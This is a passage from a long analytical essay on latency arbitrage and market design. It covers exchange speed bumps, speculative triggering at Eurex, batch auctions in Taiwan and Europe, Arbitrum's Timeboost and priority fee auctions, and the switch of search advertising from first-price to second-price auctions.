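| Options on | Start | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| French and German shares (pilot) | June 2019 | 3 ms for French shares |
| DAX, the main German share index | August 2020 | 1.5 ms, later 1 ms |
| FTSE 100 | May 2021 | 3 ms |
| EURO STOXX 50, a euro-area share index | October 2022 | 1 ms |

Eurex extended the delay to the remaining share options at the same time as the DAX options, according to Mondo Visione's *Pushing Liquidity In Options Products* (2020). Eurex's *Equity Index Derivatives* (2021) announced the FTSE 100 extension, and FX News Group's *Eurex to activate Passive Liquidity Protection in EURO STOXX 50 Index Options* covers the last extension. In 2026 the Eurex product page still described the delay as in use for options and selected futures.

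Eurex called the pilot successful and its results encouraging. It later acted on weaker signs of trouble in EURO STOXX 50 options, where it described latency arbitrage as "still moderate", though slowly increasing. It said it particularly wanted more displayed liquidity.

Le Moign provides an independent test, using trades in French share options from all of 2019. Eurex and its rival Euronext each had about half of this business both before and after the delay began. In a first comparison, Eurex's quoted spreads fell by 15.9%. The effective spread, which is closer to what takers paid, fell by only 0.6%. Trading volume on Eurex fell by 5.1%, and so did a rough indicator of high-frequency trading.

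A second comparison separates options on shares that both exchanges covered from those available on only one.

| | Spread | Amount on offer at the best price |
|---|---|---|
| Eurex, shares covered by both | −8.5% | +17.3% |
| Euronext, shares covered by both | −7.2% | +23.7% |
| Eurex, shares covered by Eurex alone | no significant change | no significant change |

Trading improved almost as much on Euronext, which had no delay, as on Eurex. Le Moign suggests that fast traders moved from Eurex to Euronext and increased competition there. The indicator of high-frequency trading fell on Eurex and rose on Euronext. If these were the same firms, the delay pushed the snipers to Euronext without putting them out of business.

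It is odd, though, that their arrival made Euronext cheaper to trade on. Le Moign discusses a model by Brolley and Cimon in which fast traders leave the exchange with the delay and spreads widen on the other exchange, as Chen and colleagues found in Canada. Something else may have affected options on the 63 shares that both exchanges covered in 2019. The options traded only on Eurex also weaken the case for the scheme, because high-frequency trading in them fell but their spreads didn't.

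The delay had limited reach because about 59% of the Eurex volume in Le Moign's data came from large trades arranged outside the order book. Le Moign notes that Aquis, another European trading platform, goes further and bars firms trading for themselves from taking resting orders.

### Two American regulators

Cboe asked the SEC in June 2019 to allow a delay of up to four milliseconds for takers on its EDGA stock exchange. A Cboe executive told Markets Media that this was how much longer a message took by standard fiber than by microwave, so a market maker on fiber could have kept up with a sniper using microwaves. Four milliseconds was too long for EDGA's quotes to count as automated under the SEC's guidance, so Cboe planned to classify them as manual, which meant giving up their legal protection against trades at worse prices elsewhere.

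The SEC rejected Cboe's proposal in its *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020), dated February 21. *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020) reports that the agency found the proposal unfairly discriminatory. The SEC also said Cboe had not shown that the proposal was "sufficiently tailored to its stated purpose" or that four milliseconds would be enough to protect a wide range of traders. Asset managers and Citadel Securities had opposed the plan.

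Six months later, the SEC approved D-Limit, which is much easier to defend as tailored because it acts only while IEX's signal is on. EDGA would have delayed every taker all day, whether or not anybody was sniping.

Futures exchanges can adopt new rules more easily, because they can certify for themselves that a rule complies with the law. ICE Futures US did so on February 1, 2019 for a three-millisecond delay on orders that take liquidity in its daily gold and silver futures. ICE hoped to attract traders who stayed away because they were too slow, according to CAIA, an association for investment professionals. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) put the plan on hold to collect comments, then let it go ahead on May 15.

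The approval was narrow. JD Supra's *Bridging the Week* (2019) explains that ICE's rule named no contracts or length of delay, but CFTC staff supported it only for the two metals contracts and a three-millisecond delay. BNN Bloomberg's *Flash Boys Speed Bump for Futures Gets Regulator Go-Ahead* describes trading in both contracts as extremely low, so the decision put very little business at risk.

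Berkovitz (2019), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz*, disagreed with even this much, calling delays that deliberately disadvantage particular strategies "discriminatory" and "anti-competitive". MFA, which represents fund managers, had complained that the delay would give providers an informational advantage. The same problem arose in Canada, but it should be smaller for a contract that trades on only one exchange, because providers can't learn of an order from pieces of it sent to other exchanges.

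### Racing in nanoseconds

Eurex has no such delay in markets that lead others, such as DAX index futures, and traders there have found ways to start an order before they know whether they want to send it, a practice known as speculative triggering. This is worthwhile because a switch in the exchange's network begins forwarding a message as soon as the first bytes arrive, and those bytes reserve the message's place on the line to the next switch. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that the price and quantity can follow up to 100 nanoseconds later. A firm can therefore claim a place in the queue, read the latest market data and then decide whether to complete the order.

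In July 2020 Eurex introduced a range of network addresses for messages that it would discard, to keep abandoned orders out of its trading system.

Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports allegations by Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, that some competitors have gone much further. Eurex limited each line to 30,000 Ethernet frames, or complete network messages, per second. According to Mosaic, rivals were sending millions of fragments per second, each too incomplete to count as a frame. When market data arrived, a firm could use the fragment it was already sending as the start of its order.

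The eight-byte opening part of an Ethernet message takes 6.4 nanoseconds to send at Eurex's network speed of 10 gigabits a second. Light travels about two meters in that time. The largest gain Mosaic measured in its laboratory was also 6.4 nanoseconds.

Mosaic tried the technique over ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. It says its orders in DAX futures were first to reach the book 28% of the time, up from 7%, and it estimated that not using the method was losing it €75 million in revenue a year. If Mosaic's figures are right, the case resembles Hendrycks's example of an agent told never to break the law competing with one told not to get caught. But Mosaic accepted a limit on its methods, not on how much profit it wanted, and Eurex denies that anyone broke the rules.

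Eurex told Global Trading that it allows what it calls advanced speculative triggering, and that its checks have found no abuse. In its view, the limit did not apply to bytes sent before a frame, because those bytes are not a frame. Mosaic asked a court in Wiesbaden to make the state supervisor intervene. In December 2024 the court ruled that Mosaic had no standing, because the supervisor acts only in the public interest. The court did not decide whether the technique was legitimate. Mosaic complained to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, in February 2025.

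Eurex then tightened the rule. From April 20, 2026, it applies the same limit of 30,000 per second to every packet it can detect on the line, including malformed ones, and forbids traffic designed to get around the limit. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* consider this a ban on the technique Mosaic described. Eurex says the change is a routine improvement in monitoring and that advanced speculative triggering remains legal.

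Other exchanges were stricter. Global Trading reported in February 2026 that Cboe had joined the New York and Hong Kong exchanges in clarifying that they prohibit the corrupted version. By March 24, PTG, a lobbying group for proprietary trading firms, had forced the SEC to suspend Cboe's rule.

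## Trading in batches: Taiwan, European periodic auctions and why exchanges hold back

Firms race over nanoseconds in DAX futures because the exchange handles messages in the order they arrive. In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a remedy called the frequent batch auction, in which an exchange collects messages for a short interval and treats them as simultaneous.

Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) set out the steps of a batch auction in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. At the end of each interval, the exchange processes all cancellations, then combines the remaining orders into a demand curve and a supply curve. All trades take place at the price where the two cross. If there are too many orders to fill at that price, those left over from earlier intervals trade first, and the exchange breaks any remaining ties at random. A trader can therefore gain priority by leaving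 an order in place from an earlier interval, but not by arriving a microsecond sooner within the same one.

### One out-of-date quote, two exchanges

Suppose there are five equally fast firms. One is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01 when news raises the share's value from $10.00 to $10.06.

On a continuous exchange with five firms, as in the earlier example, the market maker cancels in time in only one race out of five. In the other four, a sniper buys the shares at $10.01 and makes $50 at the market maker's expense.

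On an exchange with one-millisecond batches, all five messages usually arrive in the same interval. The exchange then cancels the quote before matching any orders, so the snipers get nothing and the market maker keeps its $50.

The market maker is fairly safe even if its cancellation comes too late for the batch. A sniper that offers $10.01 will lose to one that offers $10.03, and the bidding continues until the price is close to $10.06, so the market maker loses almost nothing when it sells. A sniper can still make the full profit if its order is the only one to arrive before the interval ends, because nobody bids against it.

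That will seldom happen. If a firm is faster than its rivals by a time δ, an interval lasts τ, and news arrives at a random moment, the chance that the interval ends between the firm's message and its rivals' is

δ/τ

With a lead of 10 microseconds, this is 1% for one-millisecond batches and 0.01% for batches of a tenth of a second.

Spreads should narrow under batching because market makers lose little to snipers. Firms can still pursue profit as hard as before, but they need to be good at judging what a share is worth rather than at reacting first.

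### Taiwan's test in reverse

Exchanges rarely switch between batch auctions and continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange did on March 23, 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange said it was the only major market running such auctions throughout the day, and that continuous trading would be more efficient. If batch auctions suppress sniping, sniping should have increased after the change.

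Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese shares before and after the switch to continuous trading. The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, so they matched each share with a Korean one of similar size, volume and volatility. Their main comparison is between November 2019 to January 2020 and May to July 2020, leaving out the months in between. Since an auction has no quotes in the usual sense, they used the best unfilled buying and selling prices left after each one.

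The table gives averages in basis points. The last column shows the estimated change relative to Korea, with controls for volume, volatility and trade size.

| | Batches | Continuous | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact after 15 seconds (adverse selection) | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Realized spread (what providers keep) | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Effective spread (what takers pay) | 22.38 | about 23.5 | +5.1% |

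Adverse selection rose substantially, as the theory predicts. It is less certain that takers pay more. The effective spread is the sum of the other two rows, but a 36.4% rise in the first is 1.7 basis points and a 10.9% fall in the second is 1.9, which would make trading slightly cheaper. The direct estimate, however, is that the effective spread rose by about 1.1 basis points. Indriawan and colleagues converted standardized regression results into percentages, so some of these figures must be rough.

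The pattern across shares supports their explanation. Price impact rose by 39% in the busiest third of shares, where they expected the most races, and by 33% in the quietest third. Takers' costs rose in the busiest shares but did not change significantly in the quietest.

The data do not identify traders, so we have to infer who gained. Volume rose by 5.8% relative to Korea, mostly in the busiest shares, even though those shares had become more expensive to trade. Indriawan and colleagues attribute the extra volume to latency arbitrage. If they are right, snipers gained, as did the exchange, which earns fees on volume, while investors who traded against standing orders in busy shares lost.

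The effect of the switch to continuous trading on market makers is less clear. Measured over 15 seconds, their margin net of a 15-basis-point tax on their sales fell from 2.73 basis points to 0.07. Some of that fall may reflect lower costs, since a market maker that can trade at any moment doesn't have to hold an unwanted position for five seconds. The result also depends on the horizon, since the margin after the switch was 2.91 basis points when measured over five seconds.

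There is some direct evidence on who gained earlier, when Taiwan shortened the interval between auctions in 2013–2015. *委託決策、委託交易品質與成交量能* (2024), a study of order choices and execution in those years, reports that institutions' share of trading value rose by about 1.56% after the second reform. Individuals' limit orders in large companies became less likely to trade.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports that the 2020 switch to continuous trading narrowed spreads and made prices more stable, whereas Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads and 5.4% more volatility. Both found higher volume. Citadel Securities makes its money in continuous markets, and I would give more weight to Indriawan and colleagues' share-by-share matching with Korea, but the disagreement shows that results for a year like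 2020 depend heavily on the comparison market.

Taiwan's batches were also 5,000 times as long as a one-millisecond batch. The study is good evidence that abolishing batches increases adverse selection, but it provides much less evidence about how much waiting would hurt market makers if batches were very short.

### Periodic auctions in Europe

European periodic auctions also match orders at a single price, but they run alongside continuous trading. Traders' orders trigger each auction, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Reviews Periodic Auctions* (2018), so the auctions don't occur at regular intervals. An exchange operator writing in The TRADE explains that the auction then stays open for a short, random time while the exchange displays the likely price and volume.

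Periodic auctions have grown quickly from a low base. FESE (2019), which represents European exchanges, put them at about 2% of trading. ESMA's figures, cited by its stakeholder group SMSG (2026), show a rise from 3.1% of EU trading in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025. Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) puts them at 7.9% of all European activity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier. By the odds formula, they grew about 3.7% a month faster than other trading over that year, a slightly higher rate than IEX's in the United States.

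The 10.4% figure for July 2026 in Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) excludes trading away from exchanges, which makes it look like another jump. With that trading included, the share was about 7.5%. It then fell by about one percentage point in August, according to Rosenblatt's *European Securities Volumes* (2026).

Traders may have had reasons other than escaping snipers for choosing these auctions. In 2018 the EU began capping "dark" trading, in which nobody can see the orders beforehand, and FESE agreed with ESMA that much of the auctions' early growth came in shares that had hit the cap. The cap explains recent growth less well, because SMSG points out that periodic auctions have grown at a similar pace in Britain, which has dropped its cap. SMSG thinks the random closing time may explain part of the growth because it removes fast traders' advantage, but warns that markets were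 calmer after 2022, which tends to favor alternatives to continuous trading.

There is little research on whether the auctions reduce sniping. Zhang and Ibikunle (2021), in *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, used the caps as a natural experiment and linked periodic auctions to lower adverse selection costs. In that draft, the auctions also offset some of the liquidity loss caused by the caps. The published version, *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, instead associates them with a significant decline in liquidity and in how well prices reflect information. The caps both reduced dark trading and increased periodic auctions, so the effects of these two changes are difficult to separate.

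Besson, Falck and Morin (2026), in *Where to best source Passive Liquidity*, found that periodic auctions' share of liquidity fell from 19% to 13% when prices were trending, while the main exchanges' share rose from 44% to 51%. If that holds generally, traders use the auctions least when quotes are most likely to go out of date. The researchers work for Euronext, which competes with Cboe, the operator of about three-quarters of the auctions.

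Like IEX, periodic auctions are also too small to end the race by themselves, since more than 90% of European trading takes place elsewhere.

### What exchanges would give up

If batch trading would save investors money, an exchange should be able to win customers by offering it. Budish, Lee and Shim explain why the big American exchanges haven't offered it. Any US exchange can trade any listed share, and brokers can compare prices on all of them at almost no cost. Competition has therefore driven the average trading fee down to $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade.

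Each exchange has a monopoly on fast access to its own market, because a computer in Nasdaq's data center gives no advantage in a race on the New York Stock Exchange. Stock exchanges sell this access as data feeds and colocation, the right to keep a computer beside the exchange's own, whereas some blockchain networks sell priority openly. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main exchange groups earned $675–790 million from these services in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees. Assuming growth of 10% a year, they estimate $1.3–1.5 billion for 2022.

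In their model, a single exchange that adopted batches would win business because market makers could offer better prices there. It could charge a fee up to the amount that traders saved. But if a second exchange copied it, competition would eliminate that fee, and neither exchange could still make money by selling faster access.

Suppose two exchanges each earn $10 million a year from speed. One switches to batches and earns $30 million in fees in the first year. The other then copies it, and from that point both earn nothing. The innovator is $20 million ahead after the first year but forgoes $10 million in each later year, so by the end of the fourth it is worse off than if it had never switched. (These numbers are invented, but the payoffs are in the same order as in the model.) Both exchanges do better by not adopting batches, and they can reach this outcome without any agreement between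 them.

A new exchange has no speed revenue to lose. In the model, it would also avoid the usual problem of needing customers to attract customers, since brokers would send it orders as soon as it had the best price. But it would have to recover its startup costs before established exchanges copied it. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that regulators could give the first adopter a short period of exclusivity or make entry cheaper, and they estimate that a modest intervention would be enough. Requiring every exchange to trade in batches would also work.

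These conditions do not hold everywhere. The E-mini trades only in Chicago, so an entrant could not offer batches in the same contract. Taiwan's share trading is also highly concentrated on one exchange. Indriawan and colleagues suggest a simpler motive there, that continuous trading produces more volume and so more fees. That motive should be weaker in the United States if trading fees are as low as Budish, Lee and Shim estimate.

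Europe provides only a partial test of the model, because its periodic auctions are a loose version of the proposed design and the model relies on American rules that steer orders to the best displayed price. The auctions gained share gradually over eight years, without the rapid shift that better prices would seem to cause. Cboe kept its continuous order books, so it could earn money from the auctions without giving up what it earns from speed. It took the same approach in the United States, where in 2021 it won approval for periodic auctions on its small BYX exchange and planned to run them beside the existing order book.

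### Waiting, deadlines and divided markets

*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) identifies two drawbacks of batching: traders have to wait, and they can't be sure their orders will trade, because the auction chooses at random among orders at the clearing price. The wait could be very short, since Budish, Lee and Shim have in mind intervals of less than a millisecond. In SPY, one of the most heavily traded American funds, 97.6% of milliseconds on an average day see no trade and no change in the best quotes, so a batch that short would seldom delay anything.

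Shorter batches, however, give less protection. With a lead of 10 microseconds, the ratio of lead to batch interval (δ/τ) rises from 1% to 10% when the interval is cut from one millisecond to a tenth of a millisecond. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the total cost as U-shaped, because prices go out of date in long intervals and sniping continues in short ones. The best length probably differs by security.

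Critics also expect the race to move to the end of each interval, because the trader that can wait longest before sending its order has the latest news. Speed would therefore still have some value. But a firm with a 10-microsecond lead gains only from news that arrives in one 10-microsecond window per interval, and it must then outbid any other firm whose order also arrives in time. Markets Media quotes Budish as claiming only that batching "substantially reduces the value of a tiny speed advantage".

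The random closing times of Europe's periodic auctions make it risky to wait until the last moment, because the auction may close first. Random closing alone doesn't protect a slow market maker with an outdated quote, since the auction can still close after a sniper's order arrives and before the market maker's cancellation does. Most of the protection against sniping comes from collecting orders into a batch and making snipers bid against one another.

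Random closing times also cause the same trouble for split orders as Alpha's random delay did in Toronto, because a broker can time the pieces to take effect together only if the closing time is fixed. Budish, Lee and Shim say that such timing is now widespread, and their model assumes batches short enough for it to work.

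## Arbitrum Timeboost: selling time priority instead of racing for it

Batch auctions shrink the reward for being slightly faster. Arbitrum One, a blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum, tried selling a head start. A computer called the sequencer orders Arbitrum's transactions, and until April 2025 it ordered them by arrival time. Many of these transactions are trades with pools, programs that hold two currencies and quote a price from a formula. When the price of ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, rises on a large exchange such as Binance, a pool keeps selling ether at the old price until somebody trades with it, so the first trader to arrive takes the profit. Searchers are traders who compete for these profits. They can't control how long a message takes to cross the public network, so some send many copies of the same transaction and hope that one arrives early. The late copies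 fail, but they still take up space on the chain, and the searcher pays a fee for each one.

### Why searchers send copies

Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this race as a lottery. Each copy takes a random time to arrive, so a searcher who sends twice as many copies as a rival is twice as likely to be first. If N searchers compete for a gap worth V and each copy costs C, each of them sends

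k = (N − 1)/N² × V/C

If five searchers compete for a $10 gap and each copy costs one cent, each searcher sends 160 copies. Together they spend $8 to win $10, and each expects to keep 40 cents.

Timeboost, which began on April 17, 2025, auctioned an "express lane" one minute at a time. Bidders submitted sealed bids in the first 45 seconds of the preceding minute, and the remaining 15 seconds were for settling the payment. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, subject to a minimum that started at 0.001 ETH (about $3). During the minute they had won, the sequencer processed the winner's transactions on arrival and delayed everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

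Suppose the price moves on Binance. A rival's transaction reaches the sequencer 20 milliseconds later, and the lane holder's arrives after 60. Timeboost delays the rival's by 200 milliseconds, so it takes effect at 220 milliseconds while the lane holder's takes effect at 60, and the slower firm wins. Unlike IEX's coil, Timeboost let a firm pay to avoid the delay.

According to *Automate Timeboost Proceeds Split*, a proposal to Arbitrum's token holders, 97% of the auction payments went to the treasury they control and 3% to a fund for developers. *Buying Time* (2023), which set out an early version of the design, predicted that searchers would spend most of their resources on bids instead of speed. Capponi and Zhu's model has a similar result. The auction's winner still sends copies, but the losers cut back by more than the winner adds, because most of their copies would now arrive too late.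 The platform's revenue rises in the model, so an exchange that profits from selling speed would have less reason to resist this reform than batch auctions.

### Did the racing stop?

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other chains (Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche) from two months before the launch to two months after. They counted a transaction as a repeat if the same sender had sent an identical one within the same two-second window. Their regression controls for lasting differences between the chains and for anything that affected all five on the same day.

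Repeats on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations relative to the other chains. In a second regression, using Arbitrum alone, they fell by 44%, or by 36% with more controls for fees and volatility. The 95% confidence interval for the 44% estimate runs from an 11% fall to a 65% fall, and the interval for the 36% estimate just includes no change.

The direction of the effect is believable, but five chains are very few for this method, and only one of them changed its rules. Capponi and Zhu acknowledge the problem and report that the results hold when standard errors are calculated differently. But that calculation treats each day as independent evidence, and busy days tend to cluster.

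Their other main result, that revenue rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, is less informative. They define revenue as fees on failed repeats plus auction payments, which were zero before the launch. The amounts also look wrong. Their summary table gives Arbitrum an average of 57 a day, or about 6,900 ETH over the 121 days if the unit is ETH. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025), since extended to April 2026, counted only 2,443 ETH of auction payments in Timeboost's first year. Fees on failed repeats can't plausibly make up the difference, because Base had three times as many repeats and averaged half an ETH a day.

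Messias and Torres also found that 30% of express-lane transactions failed, and they argue that Timeboost moved spam into the lane instead of getting rid of it.

Capponi and Zhu count identical copies, including those that succeed, while Messias and Torres count all failed transactions. A lane holder's transaction can fail without any race if the sequencer first processes a delayed transaction that the holder can't see and that changes the pool's price. The lane also carried only 4.5% of transactions, and failures across the whole chain fell slightly, from 13.8% of transactions before the launch to 12.6% afterward. The studies can therefore both be right that searchers sent fewer copies and that the lane's users still wasted a lot of space.

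Neither study observed spending on fast connections or computers. Capponi and Zhu infer from the decline in copies that speed competition fell, but racing continued outside the express lane. According to Messias and Torres, 64% of the arbitrage trades between Arbitrum's pools and outside exchanges still went through the ordinary queue after the launch. Trades in the express lane were more valuable on average, at $2.54 each compared with $1.11 in the ordinary queue.

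### Who won the lane

Anyone could bid, but few did so for long. Messias and Torres found 40 bidders and 32 winners in almost 495,000 auctions, with a median of two bids per auction. Selini Capital won 46% of rounds and Wintermute won 32%. Both are trading firms that specialize in arbitrage between Arbitrum and outside exchanges. Kairos, a resale service, won 22%, and all other bidders together won 0.26%. These shares give a Herfindahl index of about 0.36.

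The data on these shares begin with the first auction, so they can't show whether selling priority changed which firms were ahead. Messias and Torres think the two leading firms probably already had very fast systems. If so, the same firms may have been ahead when traders were still racing for priority.

The winners kept a good part of what they earned, at least over the full year. Messias and Torres estimate that Wintermute paid 1,079 ETH for the lane and made 2,267 ETH from arbitrage in it, while Selini paid 1,009 ETH and made 2,648 ETH. With only two serious bidders, the second-highest bid was often well below the winner's.

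Estimates for shorter periods are much less reliable. In *TimeBoost*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) valued each trade at Binance's prices five seconds later. The table shows their totals for all trades, in thousands of dollars.

| | Wintermute | Selini |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, trading profit | 578 | 496 |
| August 2025, paid for the lane | 342 | 237 |
| June–August 2025, trading profit | 863 | 1,074 |
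| June–August 2025, paid for the lane | 1,138 | 1,087 |

Both firms made money in August but appear to have lost money over the whole summer. The three-month data omit about 9% of blocks, which could explain Selini's small loss but not Wintermute's. Mamageishvili and colleagues prefer to exclude trades that lost money, since a firm may make those to rebalance its holdings. With those trades excluded, each firm made about $1 million over the summer. But excluding every loss would make almost any trader look profitable.

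### Forecasting or funding?

Bidders had to decide what a minute of priority was worth before the minute began. Nobody forecast single minutes well, although selling the lane in advance might be expected to reward the best forecaster. In August, the correlation between a winner's bid and its profit from that minute was 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini, even with losing trades left out. Wintermute's bids thus accounted for about a tenth of the variation in its profits.

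The correlation between bids and profits rose to 0.83 when Mamageishvili and colleagues added up both over half an hour. This fits the theory that arbitrage profits are proportional to the variance of prices, because bidders can more easily tell that a volatile afternoon has begun than predict which minute will be most profitable. Bidders also seem to have followed a simple rule of bidding according to recent profits, since bids correlated more strongly with profits in the previous minute (0.50) than with profits in the minute being sold (0.27).

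Forecasting doesn't explain the ranking of the two leaders either. Wintermute's bids predicted profits slightly better in August, but Selini's were slightly better over June to August.

Capital may matter more. In the discussion of Offchain Labs' *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions* (2026), a proposal to replace Timeboost, one searcher wrote that competing with Wintermute was impossible. Wintermute could trade with a huge amount of money in the minute it had bought, so the same minute was worth more to it than to a small trader.

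Suppose firms can make a 0.02% profit on everything they trade in a given minute. A firm able to trade $100,000 expects to make $20, and one able to trade $20,000 expects $4. If each bids its full value, the larger firm wins, pays the smaller firm's bid of $4 and keeps $16. The smaller firm would win only if it knew the minute was at least five times as profitable as its rival believed, and no bidder could forecast that well.

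This account comes from one disappointed competitor, and the sums traded in an ordinary minute were not enormous. In the August data, the average express-lane trade was about $2,200 and Wintermute made 106 trades a round, for a total of roughly $235,000. But a few volatile minutes produced much of the profit, and extra capital is most useful in those minutes. The searcher also needs money both in the pools' currencies and on the outside exchange.

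Messias and Torres note that the two dominant bidders capped their bids and together still won nearly every auction. A cap limits what a firm will risk in one minute, but we can infer little from it about how much profit the firm wants in total.

### Resale through Kairos

The winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks produced during their minute. Kairos bought whole minutes and resold access in smaller pieces. It collected transactions for about 100 milliseconds at a time and sent them through the lane in order of profitability. At first it won few rounds, under 3% in August 2025. It then opened a separate subscription service for arbitrage with outside exchanges.

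*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that on February 12, 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding or cut their bids sharply and began getting access through Kairos, which won nearly every round at close to the minimum price. Arbitrum raised the minimum substantially on February 18, and for a while nobody would pay it. After Arbitrum lowered it on February 25, Kairos won about 78% of rounds.

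The price paid fell from 62.7% of the highest bid to 14.8%, or from about $12.50 to $3 when the highest bid is $20. The searchers' estimated trading profits stayed much the same.

Resale could have succeeded for three reasons. Splitting the minute into pieces might have let more searchers use the lane, each when it had the best opportunity. Selling at the last moment might have raised profits by removing the need to forecast. Or the two leading firms might have stopped bidding against each other. The first two should have increased total profits, and the first should also have brought in new firms. The resale study favors the third explanation, weaker competition, because the same firms dominated and profits barely moved while the auction's revenue collapsed. It found no evidence of an explicit agreement. Because the subscription payments are private, we can't tell how Kairos and the two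 firms divided the savings.

Resale also made the lane less reliable. About 41% of the transactions Kairos sent through it failed. In one block, Messias and Torres found that the last four of six Kairos transactions failed, although all six worked when they replayed each one alone at the top of the block. Kairos had apparently not checked whether the transactions conflicted. Customers paid Kairos nothing for failed transactions, so they could spam the lane at little cost.

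The two leading firms were still doing most of the arbitrage and had only changed how they bought access, so counting auction wins would give the false impression that selection had removed them within days.

### An auction every 125 milliseconds

Arbitrum's token holders voted in September 2026 to replace Timeboost. Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* dates the new system to September 23. Each transaction can now carry a priority fee. The sequencer collects transactions for 125 milliseconds, then processes them from highest fee to lowest, breaking ties by arrival time. The searcher who pays most still trades first and captures the price gap, so the system is not a uniform-price batch auction.

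Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains how transactions with low fees avoid waiting forever. After each round, every transaction left in the queue moves up as if its fee had risen by a quarter of the lowest fee accepted in that round. If the lowest accepted fee stays at 8 units, a transaction offering nothing gains 2 units a round, at no extra cost to its sender, and gets ahead after four or five rounds, or a little over half a second.

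Searchers no longer have to predict what a minute of priority access will be worth, or pay for the whole minute. A small trader can bid for a single price gap that it has already seen. This should reduce the advantage of traders with better forecasts or more capital, but the system has run for only two weeks.

Better evidence comes from Base, which has ordered transactions by fee for longer. In July 2025 it replaced one auction every two seconds with ten auctions of 200 milliseconds each. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 searchers with 8,053 other users who were about as active. They estimate that the change cut searchers' fees by 59% of their earlier average. All three researchers work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum.

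Speed still decided some of these contests, because a transaction in an earlier round beats a higher bid in a later one. Anchuri and colleagues found that a lower bidder beat a higher one by arriving sooner in at most 1.9% to 2.7% of contested opportunities, weighted by value. The proportion could be larger on Arbitrum, where rounds are shorter. The sequencer's operator may set their length from 25 to 250 milliseconds over the next two years, and shorter rounds bring the system closer to the old rule of first come, first served.

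## Advertising auctions that changed their payment rule

Under Timeboost, the winner paid the second-highest bid, whereas Arbitrum's searchers now pay the fees they offer. Advertising platforms have changed their payment rules in both directions and on a much larger scale. Search engines moved from first-price toward second-price rules in the early 2000s. Around 2017 to 2019, most exchanges for display ads (the banners and boxes on web pages) switched from second-price to first-price auctions.

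### The sawtooth in search advertising

Overture, which Yahoo bought in 2003, sold links that appeared with search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click for each keyword, the highest bidder got the top spot, and each advertiser paid its own bid when somebody clicked its link. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) explain why bids under this rule never stabilize. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, and the minimum bid is $0.05.

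| Step | A's bid | B's bid | Top spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| B outbids A | $0.60 | $0.61 | B |
| A gives up and drops to the minimum | $0.05 | $0.61 | B |
| B lowers its bid to just above A's | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
| A takes the top spot | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| They outbid each other by a cent at a time | up to $0.60 | up to $0.61 | alternates |

The cycle then starts again. On a chart, the bids form a sawtooth, climbing slowly and falling suddenly. With Overture's autobidder, an advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click. The program then raised the bid a cent at a time to get the highest position it could, and lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing that position. Edelman and Ostrovsky found the sawtooth pattern for most keywords in Overture's records from June 2002 to June 2003.

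The autobidder bid for the top position even when second place would have been more profitable. An ad in second place gets about 78% as many clicks as one at the top. If B pays $0.61 a click for the top spot, it makes a profit of $19 on 100 clicks. In second place at $0.05 a click, it would get 78 clicks and make about $58. A program that maximized B's profit would have taken second place once the top spot cost more than about $0.22 a click.

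Because of the cycling, B held the top spot only half the time, even though it valued the spot most. Cycling could also reduce Overture's revenue. If there is only one spot to sell, the price climbs from $0.05 to $0.60 and averages about $0.33. In a second-price auction where advertisers bid their true values, B would pay $0.60 every time.

The actual loss was much smaller, and most keywords showed none. Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue from 1,000 leading keywords with what it might have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others. Honest bidding is the best strategy in a VCG auction, so they needed to know what a click was worth to each advertiser, and they used its highest bid of the week. They estimate that a VCG auction would have earned 34% less than Overture did for the average keyword, but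 7% more for keywords with at least ten bidders. They consider these popular keywords the most relevant because the number of bidders was growing.

Edelman and Ostrovsky call these estimates lower bounds, since a click may be worth more to an advertiser than the advertiser ever bids. But according to a footnote, they calculated Overture's actual revenue by charging each advertiser one cent more than the next bid below. Under a first-price rule, any advertiser who bid more than one cent above the next bid paid more than they calculated, so the true gain from switching could be less than 7%.

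### What the generalized second-price rule changed

By 2005, Google and Yahoo had both moved to versions of the generalized second-price rule. In its simplest form, the advertiser in each position pays just enough to beat the bid below it. (Google also took account of how often people clicked on each ad.)

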